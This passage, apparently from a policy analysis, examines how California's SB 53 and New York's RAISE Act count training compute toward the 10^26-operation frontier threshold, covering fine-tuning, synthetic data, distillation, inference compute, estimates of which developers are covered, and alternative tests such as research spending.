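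New York's new office can issue regulations, as Davis Polk notes, so it could clarify the rule. In California, a court would have to decide the question or the legislature would have to amend the act.

The two states may also differ if A and B are working together. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B agreed in advance to split the training between them, they would be one person that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and so a frontier developer. SB 53's own definitions contain no such phrase, and its affiliate rule adds together only revenue. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends treating formal partners as a single developer, because otherwise they could pass an unfinished open-weight model from one to another so that none of them crossed the threshold.

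### Further training by the original developer

If A adds the extra 2 × 10^25 operations itself, its new version is a frontier model and A is a frontier developer on every reading. A becomes a frontier developer when it starts the additional training, or on the first day of the original run if it planned both stages from the start. The earlier version used 9 × 10^25 operations, so it remains below the threshold.

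Small updates can also take a model past 10^26 operations. If A adds 3 × 10^24 operations to the same model every quarter, the fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. But if A makes four separate versions of the original model, each with 3 × 10^24 additional operations, each version totals only 9.3 × 10^25. The definition applies to one model at a time, so training used for one version should not count toward another.

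The rule has no time limit. If A releases its model in 2026 and resumes training it in 2028, the 2026 run still counts. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt models that a developer obtains free from others, but would let regulators count those the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Without this exception, a company could publish a half-trained model and then leave the earlier training out of its compute total.

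They would also exempt fine-tuning that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer could justify the exemption to an auditor. The state laws count all fine-tuning. A developer whose model had used 9.9 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold if it used another 2 × 10^24 to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Few developers are likely to be this close to the threshold, but those that are would have a small reason to do less safety training.

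### When outsiders modify a frontier model

Suppose instead that A's open-weight model used 3 × 10^26 operations and that B fine-tunes it with another 10^24. A is a frontier developer because of the original model, and B probably isn't one. The essay *More on SB 53* raised the concern that A might have to publish a new report because of B's changes, and might even be fined for them. It proposed adding a sentence to say that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting obligations for the original developer.

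SB 53 contains no such sentence, but its wording gives A a good defence. A frontier developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a modified version, and in this case B deploys it.

A's duty to report incidents is less clear. A must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the law does not specify whether a copy that B has modified is still one of A's models. If the incident seems to result from A's original training, A would be wise to report it. A has a stronger argument that the model is no longer its own if B removed A's safeguards, but A may not know what B did.

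### Compute used to make training data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has produced. Producing it takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 400 billion active parameters produces 10 trillion tokens of training data, the calculation is

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24

Suppose a developer uses this data in a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations. The run alone is below the threshold, but the operations used to produce the data bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26.

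Neither law specifies which figure to use. A developer could argue that making data is a step before training, like collecting books, and that the laws list only stages of training. But the total "shall include" those stages, which suggests that other compute might count too. Leaving out synthetic data would also create an odd distinction. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and then learns from the better ones, and the compute for both steps seems to count. If a different model produced similar text a week earlier and the developer stored it, that compute might not count.

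Casper and colleagues would count it, along with the compute used for discarded versions and to train other models that contributed to the project. For data bought from another company, they would accept a reasonable estimate, since the buyer is unlikely to know how much compute the seller used. They criticise the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded versions. They think this would let developers move much of a project's compute into exempt activities. But they did not write their principles for any particular law, so the principles don't determine what the state laws mean.

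### New York's distillation clause

In a simple form of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce its answers. In a more thorough form, the developer runs both models on the same text and trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the answer alone, but a company that only buys access to a rival's model often can't see them.

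The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act classed a student as a frontier model even if its own training fell far short of 10^26 operations. Under the New York State Senate's text, the student qualified if

- its developer used a "supervised learning technique" with a larger model or that model's output;
- the student was smaller but had "similar or equivalent capabilities";
- the teacher's training had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute;
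- the student's own compute cost was more than $5 million.

The act did not define "larger" or "smaller". For example, a teacher might have 300 billion parameters, with 60 billion active, and its student 400 billion, with 30 billion active. The student would be larger by total parameters but smaller by active parameters. The act also had no test of similarity, so it was unclear whether a student that matched its teacher at programming but was much weaker at biology would qualify.

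The distillation clause required the teacher model to have passed the ordinary tests of operations and cost, so it did not cover a model whose teacher qualified only through distillation. Suppose a laboratory distils a $150 million frontier model into a medium-sized one for $20 million, then distils that model into a small one for $6 million. The medium-sized model could be a frontier model only under the distillation clause, so the small one would not be a frontier model. A company that distilled a rival's model would also have had trouble applying this condition, because it depended on the rival's private assessment of its own compute cost.

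The word "supervised" created another limit. In supervised learning, the developer gives a model examples paired with correct outputs and trains it to produce those outputs. Training on a teacher model's stored answers clearly fits, and so does training a model to match the teacher's probabilities.

Other techniques that use a teacher model may not fit the definition of distillation. A developer can have the teacher score the student's attempts and use the scores for reinforcement learning, which engineers usually distinguish from supervised learning. It can also have the teacher write problems and automatic tests for the student to practise on. In both cases the student learns from its own attempts, but the larger model provides much of the information about which attempts are good.

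Pre-training on text from a teacher is a borderline case. Engineers often call next-token prediction "self-supervised" because the text itself supplies the correct output. A developer could therefore have argued that such pre-training was not a supervised technique, although the arithmetic is the same as in training on a teacher's stored answers. A court might well have rejected this argument, because the clause covered "any" supervised technique and expressly included the use of a larger model's output.

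### The $5 million floor

At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a student model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

Compute cost covered only the "final training run" of the student, so it probably left out the cost of using the teacher. If a company paid a rival $30 million for access to the teacher and then spent $4 million on compute to train the student, the student would fall below the $5 million floor. The phrase was also unclear for a student trained in stages. If its developer spent $4.5 million on ordinary pre-training and $1 million on distillation, the student would exceed the floor only if both stages counted. Davis Wright Tremaine described the floor as at least $5 million spent to "distill" capabilities from a frontier model, which suggests that only the distillation would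 count.

The New York State Senate's text of the March 2025 bill set no minimum cost for individual student models, because the $5 million figure was then part of the developer test. A laboratory that had trained a $150 million frontier model would have needed a safety protocol for every student model with similar capabilities, including one that cost $500 to train. The June version moved the figure into the distillation clause, which removed those duties for student models that cost less than $5 million to train.

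A large developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total compute costs on frontier models. Any model that met the ordinary tests cost more than that alone, so this requirement could exclude only companies whose frontier models were all made by distillation.

| Models trained | Large developer under the March 2025 bill? | Large developer under the June 2025 version? |
|---|---|---|
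| One $150 million frontier model and one $6 million student | Yes | Yes |
| One $6 million student | No | No |
| Sixteen $6 million students ($96 million) | No | No |
| Seventeen $6 million students ($102 million) | Yes | Yes |
| One $6 million student and 24 students at $4 million each ($102 million) | Yes | No |

The company in the last row had duties under the March bill because all 25 students counted toward the total. Under the June version, the 24 cheaper students were not frontier models, so the total was only $6 million. A single student trained with 8 × 10^25 operations on H100 chips would have cost $112 million, so it could also have passed the $100 million threshold despite being below 10^26 operations.

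Several summaries overlooked the $100 million total and made the clause seem much broader than it was. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) presented $5 million for a distilled model as an alternative to the $100 million threshold for coverage. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the act on behalf of open-source developers, said that anyone spending more than $5 million on a distilled model would have obligations. This was wrong for most companies with a single distilled model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* described both figures correctly.

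The total also made the clause less useful for its intended purpose. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that legislators included it so that a company like DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models by distillation, would have to follow New York's rules. After the clause was removed, one of her sources said, "They just let China off the hook." But DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. At that price, it would have needed at least seventeen distilled models to become a large developer, each distilled from a model that met the ordinary tests.

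### Distilled models under the current laws

Neither current law addresses distillation, so the ordinary rule applies, and a student model is a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether any of the teacher model's compute counts as part of that training.

The compute that originally trained the teacher probably doesn't count toward the student's total. The laws add compute from the original training run to compute from later modifications of "a preceding foundation model", but distillation trains a separate model with its own parameters and doesn't modify the teacher.

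The result may be different if the student begins as a copy of the teacher. In pruning, a developer removes some of a model's parameters and retrains the rest to recover lost ability. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, removes half its parameters and spends another 10^24 on retraining. The smaller model seems to be a material modification of the larger one, which would bring its total to 2.01 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. If the company had instead used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a new model of the same size, from random parameters, on the larger model's answers, the new model would be far below the threshold, though its abilities could be very similar to the pruned model's.

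There is a stronger case for counting the compute used to run the teacher during the student's training. Suppose a student with 100 billion active parameters learns from 60 trillion tokens, and the developer runs a teacher with 600 billion active parameters on the same text to obtain its probabilities:

- Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × (6 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25
- Running the teacher: 2 × (6 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25
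- Total: 1.08 × 10^26

This training requires running the teacher at some point, so the full amount can reasonably be counted as compute used to train the student, which would make the student a frontier model. If the developer stored the teacher's outputs beforehand, it could argue that they were just data, and the question would be the same as for other synthetic data.

Most commentators have assumed that the current definition excludes distilled models. A&O Shearman wrote that SB 53 does not explicitly cover them. Curl suggested that the Department of Technology might need to count the teacher model's compute, because a developer could otherwise train a large teacher, distil it into a smaller model with frontier capabilities and release only the smaller one.

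Keeping a large teacher model internal and releasing only a smaller student distilled from it would avoid some of the laws' duties but not all of them. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use and releases a student trained with 2 × 10^25. The company is a large frontier developer because of the teacher. It needs a safety framework and must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using the teacher internally. But it doesn't have to publish a report on the student, which is the only model the public can use. If the company had no revenue, it would not have to publish a report on either model.

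### What distillation transfers, and at what cost

The sources agree that distillation can make a capable model much cheaper to train. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, wrote that it can produce powerful capabilities with "a fraction of the FLOPs". In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly using distillation to copy the abilities of its Claude models. According to Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic said that competitors could acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, but accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to US lawmakers that month. Both companies know how their models are used, but they compete with the laboratories they accused and have a commercial interest in restricting distillation.

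DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for V3 is more specific, but it does not measure the effect of distillation. Casper and colleagues point out that it leaves out the unreported cost of DeepSeek's own R1 model, which they identify as the teacher. Counting only the last part of a longer project in this way can make a model look cheap. The figure also includes the rest of V3's training, so it doesn't show how much the distillation cost or how much of the model's ability came from the teacher.

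It is harder to tell how much of a teacher's ability a student keeps. Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their main models. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples. Both were useful enough to sell, but the companies kept selling larger models at higher prices, so customers presumably found that the smaller ones did some things less well.

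A general comparison of this kind would not show whether the student has kept the particular dangerous abilities that matter most for the two laws, such as the ability to give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. A student might be weaker than its teacher at most tasks and still keep enough of such an ability to be dangerous, or it might match the teacher at programming but have lost the dangerous ability. Finding out would require testing both models on the dangerous tasks.

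### Whether distilled models need a special rule

The main reason for a special rule is that distillation weakens the link between compute and capability. If a student model can do most of what its teacher can, it makes little sense to require a report on the teacher but not the student. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn saw New York's original clause as an attempt to catch up with new training methods, and noted that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, proposed the same criteria.

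A student may also be less safe than its teacher, because a company that copies a model's abilities from its answers does not necessarily copy the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were worried about less safe copies of their products, and that a congressional committee was due to consider the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A draft of the bill called for considering sanctions on foreign companies that copied American models. Sanctions might discourage copying, but they would not require anyone to assess or explain the risks of a student that already exists.

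The AI Alliance argued that the act would put distillation at risk because a covered open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate all potential risks of any smaller model distilled from its own, which it called "clearly an impossibility". The June 2025 text only partly supports this. It required a large developer's testing procedure to consider whether someone could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer would have had to consider distillation, but not assess every distilled model separately, and most distilled models would have cost too little to count as frontier models.

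The Alliance's argument about uncertainty was stronger. The act also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control what others do with it. A developer would have had to judge in advance how much risk from student models trained by others was reasonable.

A distillation rule is also difficult to apply. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds, but they warn that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. New York's phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" would have required that kind of qualitative judgement. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would avoid that judgement, but Curl acknowledges that the necessary figures may be hard to obtain. Counting all of the teacher's compute could also make the rule far too broad, because anyone who spent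 a few hundred dollars training a small model on a frontier model's answers would also count as having trained a frontier model.

A narrower rule could apply only when the same company, or one of its affiliates, trained both models. The company would know the teacher's total training compute from its own records and would have little reason to be surprised that the law applied. A minimum for the student's own training, perhaps the 3.6 × 10^24 operations that $5 million buys on the earlier assumptions, would exclude small experiments. In the earlier example of a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a student trained with 2 × 10^25, the company would have to publish a report on the model it released. The rule would not cover a company that distilled a rival's model, which was the case New York's legislators had in mind.

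## Which developers are covered, and how well 10^26 marks the frontier

Neither California nor New York appears to have published a list of the companies its law covers. When New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement named a company or product. Each company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. Most developers of closed models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to rely on independent estimates and the companies' own statements.

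### Estimates for named models

The most useful estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of over 3,700 models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models probably trained with at least 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. Its estimates exceeded 10^26 for only two of them. The table shows those two and some well-known models with lower estimates.

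| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (unfinished) | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | High precision, but preliminary |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
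| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No figure, probably above 10^25 | Speculative |

Where a developer has published enough, Epoch AI calculates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For many closed models, it instead estimates compute from scores on several benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, and uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its score. It then takes the median of these estimates.

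The researchers tested the method on models whose compute they already knew. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure, and the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B was about a third too low.

Errors of this size matter near the threshold. Grok 3 is almost certainly a frontier model, because its estimate rests on information about xAI's hardware and training time and would have to be 4.6 times too high for the model to fall below 10^26. GPT-4.5 would exceed the threshold if its true figure were 1.6 times the estimate. Claude Opus 4 could fall on either side. Epoch AI inferred from the likely size of Anthropic's smaller models that training Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

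xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to a separate summary by Epoch AI. The mid-2025 table has no models from 2026 and gives no figure for several important earlier ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. There is therefore the least evidence about the closed models that matter most to a company's status in late 2026.

### Why the published counts conflict

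Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes two incompatible claims about who is covered. It puts the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, so that no existing model meets it, but also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The claim that no model qualifies is almost certainly wrong, because Grok 3 came out in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Epoch AI's estimate puts even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, within a factor of five of the threshold. The count of companies may rest on a misreading. Revenue matters only for a company that already meets the compute test, but Brookings describes the law as applying to frontier models and "also" to companies with revenue above $500 million, as if revenue alone were enough. Several companies could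 owe duties before anyone had finished a frontier model, since starting a large enough training run is sufficient, but that argument isn't in the article.

Shen and Lim give a third count, of three models, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. They attribute the three to "AI giants like OpenAI and xAI", and their chart, which uses Epoch AI's data, suggests they mean Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Their account of the law is partly out of date, since it includes the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer", which the legislature had removed, but this doesn't affect the count.

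Epoch AI's own estimates for GPT-4.5 conflict. Its table puts the model below the 10^26 threshold, but *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points to a higher figure. It puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, or about $100 million per 10^26 operations, and uses around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training. If OpenAI paid a similar price for its compute, $200 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26 operations. A footnote suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which would imply even more compute. These numbers are rough, but they make GPT-4.5 more likely to be a frontier model than the table suggests.

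The figures of three models and five to eight companies are consistent, because a company needs only one model or one large training run in progress to be covered. The public evidence varies considerably by company.

| Company | Public evidence | Likely status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Two models at about 5 × 10^26 | Covered |
| Anthropic | One model probably near or above 10^26, and a published plan for complying with SB 53 | Covered |
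| OpenAI | Conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5, no figures for later models | Very probably covered |
| Google | Ample computing resources, no figures for its newest models | Probably covered |
| Meta | One unfinished model at about half the threshold in 2025 | Uncertain |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Published safety policies, no known model above the threshold | Uncertain |

The companies in the table all pass the revenue test easily, xAI because SpaceX is an affiliate. So four companies are at least likely to be in the upper tier. A count of five to eight would require some of the others to have trained, or begun training, models that no public estimate includes. That is plausible given how much computing they have, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. No company is publicly known to be in the lower tier, which covers developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue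 of $500 million or less. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's table exceeds 4 × 10^25 operations.

### What companies have published

A safety framework written to comply with SB 53 is good evidence that the company behind it considers itself a large frontier developer. Anthropic released its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan is stronger evidence of Anthropic's status than the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic knows how much compute it has used.

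Older safety policies are much weaker evidence of coverage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such policies in December 2025: the eight in the table above, plus Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen promised to write them. Some of the twelve may never have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so counting policies would probably overstate the number of companies with duties under the state laws.

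New York's new oversight office must "maintain and publish a list" of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. That duty begins on 1 January 2027. Infobae names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, but the state's announcement named no companies, so this seems to be the outlet's own judgement.

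Filings don't have to include a compute figure, but only large frontier developers have to file. A company that registers is therefore in effect acknowledging that it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Google's appearance on the list would confirm that it has done so, which can't be established from existing estimates of Gemini's training compute.

A company's absence from the list will be harder to interpret. The company might be below the compute threshold, have too little revenue to be in the tier that files, keep its frontier models out of New York, or have failed to register as required. The list could also fall behind changes in revenue, because statements normally last two years, while a company can move between tiers every January. The text on Public.Law requires earlier renewal after a material change to the reported information, but revenue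 isn't among the items a statement must contain.

### Strong models below the threshold

A threshold meant to track the frontier should catch the most capable models, but for much of its history 10^26 would not have caught them. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than 6.3 × 10^25 operations by Epoch's estimate. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than many leading models but did not clearly beat them on benchmarks.

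The most striking case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its new flagship in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first new GPT model to use less than its predecessor. If the table's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was probably below 10^26 too. If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26, GPT-5 could have been above or below the threshold.

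The explanation is post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

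Suppose a developer once needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for post-training, which together are about a fifth above the threshold. With the new techniques, pre-training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations and post-training still takes 10^24. The total is now 1.3 × 10^25, about an eighth of the threshold, and the model performs as well as before.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because experiments on large models take more time and compute, and because it was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in programming, to release something soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds a physical limit, the time it takes to build data centres. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

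Both accounts treat the dip as temporary. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further growth would then increase total training compute. The researchers therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Because both state laws count reinforcement learning, such growth would bring models above 10^26 even if pre-training compute did not grow.

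Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a smaller model and probably well below the threshold. It has 49 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb for counting operations it would need about 340 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1-405B implies that it was trained on about 16 trillion. If Mistral used 30 trillion, pre-training took about 9 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning would then have had to use about ten times as much compute as pre-training to make Mistral Large 4 a frontier model, which is possible but seems unlikely.

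The models below 10^26 may not be dangerous, since a model can lead on programming benchmarks without being able to help anyone build a weapon. But a developer whose largest model is below the threshold doesn't have to publish a report on what that model can do, so the laws would not help the public find out whether it is dangerous.

### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), before any state had adopted one. They said that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They recommended it only as an initial filter. Under their proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger notification and closer study, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

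Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small new models were already outperforming much larger old ones. She expected fixed thresholds to fail, and preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and that combine compute with other measures of risk.

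Both sides agree that compute is an imperfect proxy, but they disagree about how much error is acceptable in a filter. That depends on the kind of error. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer writes an unnecessary report. If it misses a dangerous one, the developer has no duties and no official looks further, so the mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The threshold should therefore be low, with light duties just above it. The state laws impose light duties in the lower tier, but their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

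Both papers predate the reasoning techniques of September 2024, and the evidence since then mostly supports Hooker. A tenfold saving in pre-training within about a year is the kind of rapid change she described. A weaker form of Heim and Koessler's position still holds, because the saving doesn't remove the link between compute and capability. Developers who apply the new techniques to larger models should still get better results, which is why Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again.

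By 2025 the California working group was advising lawmakers to combine compute with other measures. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add a revenue test, which reduces the burden on small companies but can't extend the laws to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

### Compute spent when a model runs

Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and capability. When used, they produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they usually do better on hard problems when allowed more steps. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, so each token it produces takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. A 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations, and one that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16, a hundred times as many. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, and so is its developer's status under the two laws.

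If this model generates 10 trillion tokens a day for customers, it uses 2 × 10^24 operations daily and reaches 10^26 in fifty days. Neither law counts this compute unless the developer uses the output for further training.

Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their test scores, because these models use additional compute when answering and the usual relationship between scores and training compute may not hold. A law that uses training compute as a stand-in for capability has the same problem. One company's smaller model that reasons for an hour could be as capable of planning a cyberattack as another company's very large model that answers immediately.

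Counting this compute toward the threshold would be hard because a developer can't know before release how heavily customers will use a model. Total usage would also measure popularity more than danger. A limit on compute per answer might measure danger better, but users can often run an open-weight model for as long as they like.

### How many models will pass 10^26

If training compute starts growing again, the threshold will instead cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, very expensive or historically important.

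The forecast projects the compute of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of runs. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as it has been since 2010. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. The conservative scenario, in which investment levels off and only a few models come close to the largest, gives about 10 models above the threshold by 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive scenario gives about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

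*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, uses a similar approach. It forecasts that between 45 and 148 models (90 per cent confidence interval) will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that the number of new models above that threshold will rise every year.

So far, the known count looks closer to the conservative scenario. Epoch AI expected about ten models by 2026, but public estimates for 2025 show three or four. The slowdown in pre-training explains some of the gap, and undisclosed figures may explain the rest. These forecasts count models, not companies. A developer with five frontier models writes one safety framework, so thirty models might mean only ten regulated companies. Epoch AI also treats all versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, but the state laws can require a report for each substantially modified version.

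If the largest training run grew 4.6 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, it would reach about 5 × 10^28 in three years. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then have used about one five-hundredth as much compute as the largest, and calling it a frontier model would make little sense.

A relative threshold would avoid this. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Based on the estimates for Grok 4, the cutoff would now be 5 × 10^25 operations, half the present threshold, and would include GPT-4.5 even on the lower estimate. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret. A state agency could publish a figure every year, but it would need better information than outsiders have now.

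### Regulating by research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of focusing on single models, and that a company's spending on AI research and development would be a suitable trigger. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally, and a test based on one training run covers only a small part of that.

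Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. The $200 million figure for GPT-4.5's pre-training is 4 per cent of the 2024 total. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it once experiments are included. A test based on research spending would therefore have shown an increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while one based on training compute would have shown a fall.

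Revenue is also a measure of the company, but it may not serve the same purpose as research spending. The table compares the current laws with a research-spending test, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year.

| Company | Largest model | Revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Current laws | Research-spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with investors and no product | 5 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | No duties | Full duties |
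| Laboratory with a few early customers | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Established AI company | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
| Retailer with one large model | 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $300 million | Full duties | No duties |
| Bank with many small models | 10^24 | $50 billion | $1.2 billion | No duties | Full duties |

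Revenue is a poor substitute when a laboratory is well funded but has few sales, because it leaves out investors' money. The first laboratory spends more on research than the retailer and could well be closer to a dangerous capability, yet it has no duties under the current laws. The second laboratory has only basic duties, although it could afford to write a safety framework.

The research-spending test would also misclassify some developers. The bank would have full duties because of its fraud detection and customer service tools, unless the law limited the test to spending on general-purpose models. The retailer would have none, even though its model used as much compute as the AI company's. The test would also miss developers that spend little on research. For example, a company that copied a rival's model through distillation could stay far below $1 billion. A law could combine the tests,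 for example by giving full duties to any frontier developer with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. That would cover the second laboratory but not the first, which has no frontier model.

"AI research" would also need a careful definition. An engineer at a search company may spend half her time on a new model and half on advertising software. A chip may run experiments at night and serve customers during the day. Companies already divide such costs for tax and accounting, but not by whether the work concerns frontier AI. A company close to the threshold would also have an incentive to label its AI research as something else.

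### Who could check

Revenue is the easiest of these tests for outsiders to check, at least for listed companies. Those in the United States also report their total research and development spending, but usually not how much of it goes to AI.

Compute is harder to check, though leaked details are sometimes enough. Data reported by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 25,000 of them would complete about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. At a third of that speed, which is a realistic rate, they would complete about 2.1 × 10^25, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. On these figures, GPT-4 was certainly below 10^26, because the chips could not have done that many operations even at full speed.

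Such leaks are rare. Heim and Koessler listed outside verification as an advantage of measuring compute, and a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But it may not know whether the customer used them for one large run, ten small ones or experiments, and the largest developers own many of their chips. Employees know more than any outsider, and California's whistleblower rules protect some of them if they report that their company has wrongly claimed to be below the threshold.

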